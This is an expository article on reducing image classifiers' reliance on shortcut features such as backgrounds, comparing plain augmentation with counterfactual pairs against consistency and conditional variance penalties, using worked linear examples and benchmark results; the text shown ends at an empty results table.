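# Training image classifiers on counterfactual pairs: consistency penalties, compositional generators and plain augmentation

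## Image pairs, plain augmentation and invariance

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its answers on labelled examples agree with the labels, but does not specify which part of the picture the network should use. If most training photographs of cows also show grass, the network can classify them correctly by detecting grass, and it may then fail on a cow on a beach.

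One family of remedies trains on pairs of images, such as a photograph of a cow in a pasture and an edited copy with the same cow against a different background. The simplest version treats the edited photograph as another labelled example. A stricter version also adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the two images. It is hard to tell whether the extra term helps, because a comparison of the two versions can easily change several things at once.

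### Shortcuts and the features that should count

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a study of whether animal recognition carries over to unfamiliar places. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups it with many similar failures. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. In a more consequential example, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

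Their toy example shows why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules also score well on held-out images that repeat the pattern. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved.

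More data from the same distribution does not solve the problem either. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), which is about text classification, illustrates this with a linear model whose inputs contain a robust part and a spurious part. Both parts predict the label in the training distribution, so a model trained only on that distribution has no basis for preferring one to the other. The information needed to tell them apart has to come from another source, such as edited images.

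A *shortcut feature* is a property of the image that predicts the label in training but may not do so later. A *core feature*, such as the animal's shape, determines the label and should drive the prediction. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, define the distinction causally. In their model, an object's class affects the image through both kinds of feature, but outside interventions can change only the shortcut features, which they call "style". The split depends on the task. They list hair colour as an example of style, but it is the label in one standard benchmark. They also wonder in a footnote whether grey is an integral part of an elephant, or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Whoever makes the edited images therefore also decides which features count as core, and the training method cannot check that decision.

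### What makes an edit counterfactual

A photograph of a different cow on a beach is useful, but it differs from the original in the animal, pose and light as well as the background. A counterfactual edit of the background keeps the other three fixed. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) describes such edits using an image generator with independent mechanisms, which are parts that can change without changing the others. The generator starts from random noise. Keeping that noise and changing the class given to one mechanism shows how the same image would look with, for instance, another background.

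*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) uses "counterfactual" in the opposite sense, for an image with the cat removed and only the background left, which a person would no longer label a cat. It calls an image of the same cat on a new background "factual". Both kinds can serve as extra training data, but only the image that keeps the cat can be paired with the original to match outputs, because matching outputs on the other pair would push the classifier to give the same answer with or without the cat.

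A *counterfactual pair* is two images meant to share their core features and differ only in shortcut features. The pair need not come from editing an image. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) mentions cars of the same model photographed from different angles, and similar tissue samples from one patient under different microscopes. A real collection of pairs can fall short of this aim by missing a shortcut altogether (poor *coverage*) or changing the object by accident (*pair noise*).

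### Two objectives side by side

Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label, $f(x_i)$ for the network's output and $\ell$ for the classification loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ training images. The statistical name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

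$$L_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Now suppose that every image $x_i$ has an edited copy $x_i'$. *Plain augmentation* is the same average over twice as many images, with the copy inheriting the label:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \ell(f(x_i'), y_i)\big]$$

Nothing in this expression records that $x_i$ and $x_i'$ belong together. One could shuffle all the images and the loss would be the same. The *pair penalty*, also called consistency regularisation, puts that information in:

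$$L_{\text{pair}} = L_{\text{aug}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(f(x_i), f(x_i')\big)$$

Here $d$ is some distance between two outputs, and the *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. With $\lambda = 0$ the expression is plain augmentation. With $\lambda$ very large the penalty outweighs the classification loss. A network that gives the same answer to every image has zero penalty, so the classification loss must still count enough to prevent that solution.

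The distance can be computed at several points in the network. A common choice is the squared difference between *logits*, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Other options are to compare the probabilities or the network's internal features. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compares internal features, using generated images to make the learned representations agree across variations of the same class.

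Penalizing differences in probabilities weights image pairs differently from penalizing differences in logits. In a two-class problem, one logit $z$ gives the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. An edit that moves the logit from 2 to 4 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, while an edit that moves it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 and flips the predicted class. The squared logit difference is 4 in both cases, but the squared probability difference is about 0.01 in the first and 0.21 in the second. A penalty on probabilities therefore concentrates on pairs near the decision boundary, while a penalty on logits also acts on pairs that the network already classifies with confidence.

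This matters most for networks large enough to fit their training set perfectly. Once such a network assigns the right class a probability close to 1 for both an image and its copy, a penalty on the difference between the two probabilities has almost no effect, even though the logits may still be far apart (5 and 12 both give more than 0.99).

### Three routes to invariance

A classifier is *invariant* to a shortcut if changing the shortcut leaves its output unchanged. Plain augmentation can achieve this by randomising the shortcut in the training data, so that it no longer predicts the label. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, describe this in causal terms as removing the confounding between the shortcut and the label.

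In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. On test images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the unaltered photographs. On images that contained only background, it scored about 15%, where guessing gives 11%. But it was less accurate on the unaltered photographs, which is not so surprising, given that the ordinary networks in the same study needed the background to classify roughly 35% of the test images correctly.

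A pair penalty leaves the statistics of the data unchanged and instead penalises the output's dependence on the shortcut. For a linear score with weight vector $w$, the squared logit penalty that Bai and colleagues analyse is $\lambda (w^\top \delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the features of the two images. Any weight on a property that differs between the images therefore adds to the loss, while weight on a property they share does not.

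Other methods remove the shortcut from the representation, the internal description of the image that the final decision is based on. Bai and colleagues delete the directions in which paired images differ, then fit a classifier. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training environment. They use no pairs, but they need data grouped by environment, and the strength of the shortcut must vary between environments.

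Randomising the shortcut means training on edited images as examples, so every edited image needs a label. A background swap requires no extra labelling because the copy takes the original's label. Sauer and Geiger's generator doesn't require any either, because the label is the class given to the part that draws the shape. A pair penalty requires only that we know which two images belong together. Bai and colleagues therefore treat the labelled images and the pairs as separate inputs, and the pairs may be unlabelled. This is a practical advantage where labels are expensive and repeated photographs are cheap, but it doesn't show whether the penalty makes better use of labelled images.

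### The recurring test sets

Four test sets come up again and again. They differ a good deal in how easy it is to make a clean pair.

*Coloured MNIST* adds colour to the MNIST handwritten digits as a shortcut. In the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, the classifier must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random so that shape alone can reach only 75% accuracy. Colour (red or green) agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time at test. ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while a network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test. Sauer and Geiger use a ten-class version in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are random at test. Chance accuracy is 10% in this version and 50% in the two-class version, so their scores are not comparable.

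Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made *Waterbirds* for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Because the images are composites, pasting the same bird onto a water scene and a land scene produces an exact pair.

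*CelebA* is a collection of celebrity faces. In the usual task, the label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Clean pairs are much harder to obtain, because no mask separates a person's gender from the rest of the face. Other tasks use the same photographs, so "CelebA" in a results table does not always refer to the hair-colour task.

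*ImageNet-9* groups photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Xiao and colleagues built several variants of it, including Mixed-Same, which puts each object on a random background from its own class, and Mixed-Rand, which puts it on a background from a random class. Both are made by cutting and pasting, so editing artefacts affect them alike, and the difference in accuracy between them (the background gap) measures how much a classifier relies on the background. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) forms pairs from these variants, matching a Mixed-Same image with a Mixed-Rand image only if both contain the same object, not just the same class, at the same position and scale.

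*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses the older benchmarks coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, along with a copy of Waterbirds that has corrected labels.

### Worst-group accuracy and Group DRO

Average accuracy hides the failure at issue. Sagawa and colleagues split the Waterbirds test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. ERM's average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. This second measure is called *worst-group accuracy*, or robust accuracy in some papers. On CelebA, ERM's average accuracy was 94.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

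*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation over groups) trains for that quantity directly. In place of the average loss over all images it minimises the average loss of whichever group $g$ is currently doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $n_g$ for the number of training images in group $g$. It needs no edited images, but somebody has to record the shortcut for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues also found that it does little by itself for a network that fits its training set perfectly, because then every group's training loss is already close to zero. With standard settings Group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group. Once a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights prevented the perfect fit, Group DRO rose to 86.7% while ERM fell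 to 37.8%.

### What a fair comparison requires

To test whether the penalty improves on plain augmentation, an experiment has to train both arms on the same originals and edited copies, with the same labels and in the same proportions. The network, starting weights and length of training also have to match, so that the only difference is the $\lambda d$ added in the penalty arm. Comparing training on edits with a penalty against ERM on the original photographs does not isolate the penalty's effect, because even a large gain could come entirely from the edits.

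An otherwise careful comparison is most likely to go wrong in tuning. The penalty arm has an extra setting, $\lambda$, and researchers commonly choose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which on Waterbirds is balanced between backgrounds, unlike the training set. Each additional value of $\lambda$ is another chance to fit that validation set, so a fair comparison gives the augmentation arm as many attempts with its own settings. On Waterbirds, the stronger weight penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% but lowered ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%, so poor tuning can easily lower a baseline's accuracy by more than the pair penalty would improve it.

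Each arm also needs repeated runs, because a single run per arm cannot establish a difference of a point or two. Across ten runs of Arjovsky and colleagues' method on coloured MNIST, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the penalty arm also uses unlabelled pairs, which plain augmentation cannot use, any gain may come from the additional images. Checking this requires a separate run without them.

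## A worked example: when edited images leave the shortcut in place

A model that represents each image with two numbers can be solved by hand. Even in this model, plain augmentation and a pair penalty can produce very different classifiers from the same edited data.

### Two features and four ways to train

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The core feature is $x_1 = y + n_1$, where the noise $n_1$ has variance 1. The shortcut is $x_2 = y + n_2$, where $n_2$ has variance 0.25. Both noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero, independent of each other and of the label. The shortcut is therefore less noisy than the core feature, just as green grass may be easier to detect than a cow's outline. The classifier computes the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and predicts its sign. Training minimises the average squared difference between the score and $y$, with no intercept, on a training set so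 large that averages equal their expected values.

The solution depends only on a few averages. The average of $x_1^2$ is 2, that of $x_2^2$ is 1.25, and the products $x_1x_2$, $x_1y$ and $x_2y$ all average 1. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations:

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.25\,w_2 = 1$$

Their solution is $w_1 = 1/6$ and $w_2 = 2/3$, so ERM puts four times as much weight on the shortcut as on the core feature.

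Now let an edit reverse the sign of $x_2$ and leave $x_1$ and $y$ alone, and add such a copy for a fraction $p$ of the images. The squares keep their averages. The products $x_1x_2$ and $x_2y$ have the opposite sign in the copies, so their averages over the enlarged training set fall from 1 to $r = (1-p)/(1+p)$. The scores of an image and its copy differ by $2w_2x_2$, and the square of that averages $5w_2^2$. A pair penalty with weight $\lambda$, averaged over the pairs, therefore adds $5\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss, and the two equations become

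$$2w_1 + r\,w_2 = 1, \qquad r\,w_1 + (1.25 + 5\lambda)\,w_2 = r$$

which have the solution

$$w_2 = \frac{r}{2.5 + 10\lambda - r^2}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{1 - r\,w_2}{2}$$

Adding copies of 10% of the images gives $r = 0.9/1.1 \approx 0.818$. Plain augmentation ($\lambda = 0$) gives $w_2 = 0.818/1.831 = 0.447$, while $\lambda = 10$ gives $w_2 = 0.818/101.8 = 0.008$.

To compute accuracy, we multiply the score by $y$, so that a positive result means a correct answer. The result has mean $w_1 + w_2$ when the shortcut agrees with the label, as it did in training, and $w_1 - w_2$ when the shortcut is reversed. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{w_1^2 + 0.25\,w_2^2}$ in both cases. Accuracy is the probability that a Gaussian variable with this mean and standard deviation is above zero.

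| Training | Weights (core, shortcut) | Accuracy, shortcut intact | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the originals | (0.167, 0.667) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Flipped copies of 10% added | (0.317, 0.447) | 97.6% | 36.9% |
| The same data, penalty with λ = 10 | (0.497, 0.008) | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Flipped copies of 50% added | (0.477, 0.140) | 90.0% | 75.8% |
| Flipped copies of all images added | (0.5, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

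Adding one edited copy for every ten originals does surprisingly little. The weight on the shortcut drops by a third, but the classifier is still wrong on most images with a reversed shortcut, because the originals dominate training and still favour using it. Plain augmentation needs enough copies to outweigh the originals. The consistency penalty can work with fewer, because each pair shows which feature changed while the label stayed the same. In this model a single pair would be enough if $\lambda$ were large, since there is only one direction to rule out, whereas real images have a great many.

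Both routes to $w_2 = 0$ lower accuracy by the same 14.6 points when the shortcut holds. That loss is unavoidable, since ERM's 98.7% is the best any classifier can do on these two features while the shortcut is intact. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how often the shortcut fails. If the shortcut is reversed in fewer than about 16% of test images, ERM has the higher average accuracy, although it gets 91% of the reversed images wrong.

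### When augmentation and the penalty give the same classifier

In the last row of the table, a penalty of any weight would change nothing. For this linear model with squared loss, this happens whenever the best classifier that uses only the core feature makes errors that are uncorrelated with the shortcut over the enlarged training set. Plain augmentation then puts no weight on the shortcut and reaches the same solution as an infinitely strong penalty. Adding a copy of every image with the shortcut flipped meets this condition exactly, even in a small sample, because each image's contribution to the correlation cancels its copy's.

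The flip also works for other convex losses, such as the logistic loss. If every image has a flipped copy, the average loss is the same at $w_2$ and at $-w_2$, so convexity puts a minimum at $w_2 = 0$. This argument does not apply to a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters.

Most edits are less precise than a flip. Suppose every image gets one copy whose shortcut has extra random noise of variance $s^2$. The shortcut in the copies still agrees with the label on average, so plain augmentation leaves a weight of $w_2 = 1/(1.5 + s^2)$ on it, which approaches zero only as $s^2$ goes to infinity. A consistency penalty of strength $\lambda$ replaces the $s^2$ in that formula with $(1 + 2\lambda)s^2$. With $\lambda = 10$, noise of variance 1 gives the same classifier as plain augmentation with noise of variance 21. The penalty therefore reduces the weight on the shortcut from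 0.4 to 0.044.

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) contains a similar example, in which the spurious feature equals the output during training. There too, plain augmentation recovers the right weights, (1, 0), only as the noise goes to infinity, while a consistency penalty recovers them with a much weaker edit. The paper also proves that weight decay, an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, can't make up the difference between the two methods. The same is true in the model above, where adding weight decay to ERM moves the two weights closer together but always leaves the shortcut's weight larger, so accuracy on reversed shortcuts never reaches 50%.

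### When the pairs also change the core feature

So far a huge $\lambda$ has been harmless, because the core feature was identical within each pair and the penalty did not depend on $w_1$. Now suppose that the editing tool also adds noise of variance 0.25 to the core feature in each copy. The penalty gains a term $0.25\,\lambda w_1^2$. With copies of 10% of the images and $\lambda = 10$, the weights are (0.219, 0.012), compared with (0.497, 0.008) without this noise. With $\lambda = 1000$ they are (0.004, 0.0002), and both approach zero as $\lambda$ grows.

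With zero weights the classifier ignores its input and incurs no penalty at all. In this idealised calculation the sign of the tiny scores is still right about 83% of the time, since shrinking both weights together doesn't change the sign. But the classification loss is by then almost the same as that of a classifier that always outputs zero, and training has very little left to steer by. So with imperfect pairs $\lambda$ needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. (Bai and colleagues give risk bounds for noisy pairs of this kind.)

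### What Yang and colleagues prove

The worked example has two features and unlimited data, whereas Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare the two methods for linear regression with $d$ features and $N$ labelled examples. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each example has one or more edited copies, and the copies vary $d_{\text{aug}}$ of the $d$ dimensions. Plain augmentation fits the originals and the copies. The consistency method fits only the originals and requires every copy to get exactly the same output as its original, which corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$.

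Their main theorem gives the expected excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the true weights:

$$\text{consistency: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{plain augmentation: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

Here $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the edits. The constraint removes the varied dimensions before fitting, while plain augmentation still has to estimate a weight for each. Their simulation uses $d = 30$, $N = 50$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the edits vary 25 of the 30 dimensions, the formula gives an excess error of 0.1 for consistency and between 0.1 and 0.6 for plain augmentation. The two methods tie at 0.1 in the flip case, where every copy exactly reverses the sign of the varied features and $d'$ is zero.

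The theorem assumes that the edits do not change the true output at all, that the enlarged data determine a unique solution, and that the error is measured on the same fixed originals and copies used for training. More importantly for shortcuts, it assumes that the label noise is unrelated to the features. The edited features are then useless but not misleading, so both methods converge to the right answer and the advantage shrinks as $N$ grows.

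An appendix treats the misleading case. Each input there mixes "invariant" features, which determine the label, with "environmental" features, which depend on the label in a way that changes at test time. The edits change only the environmental features and together vary every environmental dimension. The training set is assumed to be large, and the environmental features are assumed to be uncorrelated with the label noise at test time. The model trained with the consistency penalty then puts no weight on the environmental features, and its excess error on the new distribution is of order $\sigma^2 d_{\text{iv}}/N$, where $d_{\text{iv}}$ is the number of invariant dimensions. Plain augmentation has the same error plus a term that grows without limit as the environmental features become larger at test time.

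Yang and colleagues state that this additional term is always positive, which is slightly too strong. In their proof, the term depends on the sum of the environmental features over an image and its copies, and that sum is zero with an exact flip. If balanced copies are treated as an exception, the theorem agrees with the worked example. The theorem also requires the edits to vary every environmental dimension, which is hard to do with photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a related theorem for their conditional variance penalty.

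A further theorem is about edits that change the true output. Plain augmentation then trains on wrong labels, so more data cannot bring its error to zero. The consistency arm does not fit labels to the edited copies, so with the best finite $\lambda$ its error goes to zero as $N$ grows. However, the theorem only covers error on the training distribution, and its proof uses a $\lambda$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. On data with a shortcut, letting $\lambda$ go to zero would bring back ERM and its reliance on the shortcut. The proof's $\lambda$ also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

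Their experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 10,000 labelled images and seven randomly altered copies of each, made with changes such as rotation and contrast. Plain augmentation reached 69.4% test accuracy. The consistency arm scored 62.8% at $\lambda = 0$, where the copies have no effect, 68.6% at $\lambda = 1$, 70.6% at 5, 70.5% at 10 and 68.7% at 20. It beat plain augmentation by about a point at 5 and 10 and did worse at the other settings. Its lead at $\lambda = 10$ was 2.1 points with one copy per image and 1.0 with fifteen, which fits the idea that a penalty makes better use of scarce copies. When each copy went through ten random transformations in a row, plain augmentation did better (69.7% against 69.0%), probably because many copies no longer showed the labelled object. The experiment does not test reliance on a shortcut, because the test photographs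 came from the same source as the training ones.

### Edits help only with the features they cover

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He analyse the opposite kind of edit, which changes the core features and flips the label. They also use labels of ±1, Gaussian features, squared loss and unlimited data. If the edit moves all the core features to the average of the other class, the shortcut becomes useless because the same shortcut value occurs with both labels. The solution is then the ideal classifier, which puts no weight on the shortcut.

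When an edit changes only some of the core features, the others appear unchanged with both labels, so the fitted model drops them along with the shortcut. Joshi and He compare this model with one trained without edits, scoring each by the average squared gap between its output and the ideal classifier's on test data where the shortcut is pure noise. They set all noise variances to 1 and give the core features and the shortcut a total strength of 1 each. They find that the model trained on edits has the larger error if the edited features account for less than about 0.767 of the core strength.

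The threshold seems to be wrong, though the conclusion still holds. The proof treats edited and unedited core features as uncorrelated at test time, but both follow the label, so they are correlated. When this correlation is included, the error of the partly edited model is $\tfrac{1}{2} - a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the edited share, compared with $\tfrac{1}{6}$ without edits. The two errors are therefore equal at $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

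Their experiments on text show the same pattern, though unevenly. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. When all the edits inserted words, the model's accuracy was 79.3% on other word insertions, compared with 74.9% for a baseline trained on 1,400 unedited examples. On word replacements, its accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 75.2% for the baseline. But some edits do carry over, at least between similar types. On a set of yes/no questions, training on word replacements raised accuracy on replacements of short phrases from 69.0% to 80.8%.

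Edits that change only the shortcut and keep the label carry no risk of discarding a core feature in this way, but they can still reduce accuracy if they miss a shortcut. Suppose the worked example has a second shortcut $x_3$, as clean as the first and with independent noise. ERM then gives the weights (0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Flipping the first shortcut in a copy of every image, or using a very strong pair penalty, while leaving the second shortcut alone changes the weights to (0.167, 0, 0.667), so the classifier now relies more heavily on the unedited shortcut. If only the second shortcut is reversed at test time, accuracy is 63% for ERM and 9% for the classifier trained on perfect edits of the first, because ERM's weight on the first shortcut partly offsets the errors from the second. The pair penalty doesn't prevent this, because both images in each pair have the same $x_3$.

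### Removing the confounding

Reddy and colleagues (2023) describe in causal terms which edits break the link between the core feature and the shortcut. In their model, hidden common causes (for example, where a photograph was taken) influence several factors, such as shape, colour and background. The factors do not affect one another directly, and together they determine the image through a function that is in principle invertible. Only the core factor causes the label. Their measure of confounding between two factors equals twice the factors' mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero only if the factors are independent.

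They show that randomizing the core factor, the confounded shortcuts, or both brings this measure to zero, but altering the finished image does not. CutMix, for example, pastes a patch of one image into another, and each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour.

The result holds for the generated images, but people usually train on them together with the originals, which are still confounded. If we add one copy per image to the worked example, with the shortcut chosen at random instead of flipped, the copies alone have no confounding. But the combined set has $r = 1/2$, which gives weights of (0.444, 0.222) and only 69% accuracy when the shortcut is reversed. Training on the random copies alone gives (0.5, 0), and this is in effect what Xiao and colleagues did with their random backgrounds. Flipping the shortcut gives the same weights even with the originals kept, because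 the flipped copies are confounded in the opposite direction.

Reddy and colleagues also connect this to invariance, which they define as the prediction being independent of the shortcut once the core feature is known. Their derivation lists zero confounding among the conditions for invariance, but invariance doesn't require it. The classifier trained with $\lambda = 10$ in the table ignores the shortcut almost completely, although the shortcut and the label remain strongly correlated in its training data.

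In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the image generator. On a coloured version of MNIST in which digit and colour were correlated at 0.95 in training and unrelated at test, ERM scored 69.8%. Adding images from a diffusion model that set the digit at random raised this to 80.3%, but the same intervention with a conditional GAN gave 61.3%, which is worse than ERM. All these generators learned from the minority of training images in which the colour did not match the digit, so the method needs some images that already break the shortcut. Repeating those minority images in the training set, without a generator, reached 75.4%.

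## Conditional variance penalties: photographs of the same person or object

Photo collections often contain several pictures of one person, hospitals scan the same patient more than once, and neighbouring video frames show the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (preprint 2017, journal version 2021) used such groups of images in a method called conditional variance regularisation (CoRe). It only needs an identifier, such as the person's name, for a small fraction of the training images. Nobody has to edit an image or name the shortcut.

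If two photographs show the same person and have the same label, CoRe treats anything that differs between them, such as light, pose or clothing, as a shortcut feature.

### From groups to a penalty

CoRe puts two images in the same group if they share a label and an identity. Photographs of one person with and without glasses form one group if the task is to recognise gender, but two groups if the task is to detect glasses. An image without an identifier forms its own group.

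Suppose that this gives $m$ groups, and that group $j$ contains $n_j$ images. Write $f(x_i)$ for the logit of image $x_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the average logit in the group. The variance of the logits within the group is

$$V_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \text{ in group } j} \big(f(x_i) - \mu_j\big)^2$$

and the penalty is the average of these variances over the groups, $\hat{C} = (V_1 + \dots + V_m)/m$.

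Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus $\lambda \hat{C}$. If a group has two images with logits $a$ and $b$, each logit lies $|a-b|/2$ from their mean, so the variance is $(a-b)^2/4$, a quarter of the squared logit difference used in an ordinary pair penalty. For a group of $k$ images, the variance is the sum of the squared differences over all pairs, divided by $k^2$.

Groups of one image contribute nothing to the sum but still count towards $m$. If 200 out of 10,000 groups are pairs, $\hat{C}$ is one-fiftieth of the average over the pairs alone, and $\lambda$ must be 50 times larger to have the same effect. Values of $\lambda$ are therefore not directly comparable between experiments with different shares of grouped images.

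Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried the standard deviation in place of the variance, and the classification loss in place of the logit. On a small set of face photographs, the four versions had test errors between 15.1% and 15.6%, compared with 18.1% without a penalty, and their differences were not statistically significant. Most of their experiments use the variance of the logits. They note that adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples (images with tiny changes chosen to fool a network), uses the same penalty, with mixed results.

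### Arbitrarily large shifts

Their first theorem is about logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ of the pixel values and converts it into a probability. The label is ±1. There are $q$ shortcut features, collected in a vector $s$, and they affect the image linearly:

$$x = k(\text{core features}) + W s$$

The matrix $W$ has full rank, so each shortcut has its own effect on the pixels. The core features depend only on the label and the identity, so the images in a group share them exactly. The theorem concerns the worst-case test loss as the allowed shift in the shortcuts grows without limit.

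It states that pooled training (ordinary training that ignores the groups) has an infinite worst-case loss with probability 1. As the number of images grows, the worst-case loss of CoRe with an infinite $\lambda$ approaches the lowest value that any classifier of this kind can achieve.

The proof uses the fact that shifting $s$ by $\Delta$ changes the score by $\theta^\top W \Delta$. Unless $W^\top\theta = 0$, some large shift can make the score arbitrarily wrong and the logistic loss arbitrarily large. Pooled training would reach $W^\top\theta = 0$ only if the gradient of its loss happened to vanish in every shortcut direction, which has probability zero when the shortcuts vary continuously.

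An infinite $\lambda$, by contrast, forces all images in a group to have the same score. Two images in a group differ by $W(s_i - s_{i'})$, so each difference rules out one direction. Once there are at least $q$ grouped images, not counting the first image of each group, the differences cover all the shortcut directions and $W^\top\theta = 0$ exactly.

The result for pooled training is weaker than it sounds, because any non-zero weight on a shortcut, however small, makes the worst-case loss infinite. This would happen to pooled training even if the shortcut were unrelated to the label, since chance correlations in a finite sample would leave a tiny weight on it. CoRe with a finite $\lambda$ has the same problem. In the linear example, $\lambda = 10$ left a weight of 0.008 on the shortcut.

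The result for CoRe is more informative because it gives the number of groups that is enough. That number depends on how many independent shortcuts there are, not on how strongly they predict the label. The result also requires the shortcuts to vary within groups in every direction in which they may later shift. If each person is photographed with only one camera, the penalty cannot reduce the classifier's reliance on the camera.

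Photographs do not satisfy the linear formula, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested a simple case that does not satisfy it either. The points lie in a plane, the core feature is a point's distance from the centre, and the shortcut is its angle. With 20,000 training points, 500 of them grouped, pooled training misclassified about 58% of the test points after the angles shifted. A penalty with $\lambda = 1$ produced a circular decision boundary and almost no errors. With $\lambda = 0.05$ or $0.1$, the network did well on the training data but not on the shifted points.

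### Small shifts and the size of λ

The second theorem is about a finite $\lambda$ and limited shifts. It measures a shift relative to how much the shortcut already varies within a group. If the brightness of one person's photographs has a standard deviation of 10 units, then a shift of 10 units has size $\xi = 1$ and a shift of 20 units has size $\xi = 4$. For small shifts, the theorem gives

$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \text{ordinary loss} + \sqrt{\xi}\, C$$

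where $C$ is the standard deviation of the loss within a group, averaged over groups. Minimising the right-hand side is the same as training with this version of the penalty and $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$. The penalty weight is then the size of the shift to guard against, in units of the standard deviation within groups.

This works because the variation in the loss within a group already measures how sensitive the loss is to the shortcut. Suppose there is one shortcut with standard deviation $\tau$ within a group, and the loss changes by $g$ for each unit of the shortcut. The standard deviation of the loss within the group is then $g\tau$, and a shift of $\sqrt{\xi}\,\tau$ in the harmful direction raises the loss by $\sqrt{\xi}\, g\tau$.

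The theorem's stated error term is too loose. It is of order $\max(\xi, \zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the variance of the shortcuts within a group. The penalty term is of order $\sqrt{\xi\zeta}$, which is never larger than $\max(\xi, \zeta)$, so the stated bound allows an error as large as the penalty. The squared shift is at most about $\xi\zeta$, and using this in the proof gives errors of order $\xi\zeta$ and $\sqrt{\xi}\,\zeta$. Both are much smaller than the penalty term when the shortcuts vary little within groups.

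The theorem also assumes unlimited data. It applies to the standard deviation of the loss, whereas most of the experiments penalise the variance of the logits. So it explains why a larger expected shift calls for a larger $\lambda$, but it doesn't give the value to use in those experiments.

### Experiments with reversed shortcuts

Most of the experiments use CelebA, though not its usual hair-colour task. The network has five layers and takes 64 by 48 pixel images. In each comparison, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained the same network on the same images with and without the penalty, using weight decay both times, and averaged the errors over five runs. They tested both versions on an ordinary test set, where the shortcut predicts the label as it did in training, and on a changed test set, where that relation no longer holds and in most cases is reversed.

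| Task and shortcut | Grouped images | Pooled: ordinary / changed | CoRe: ordinary / changed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
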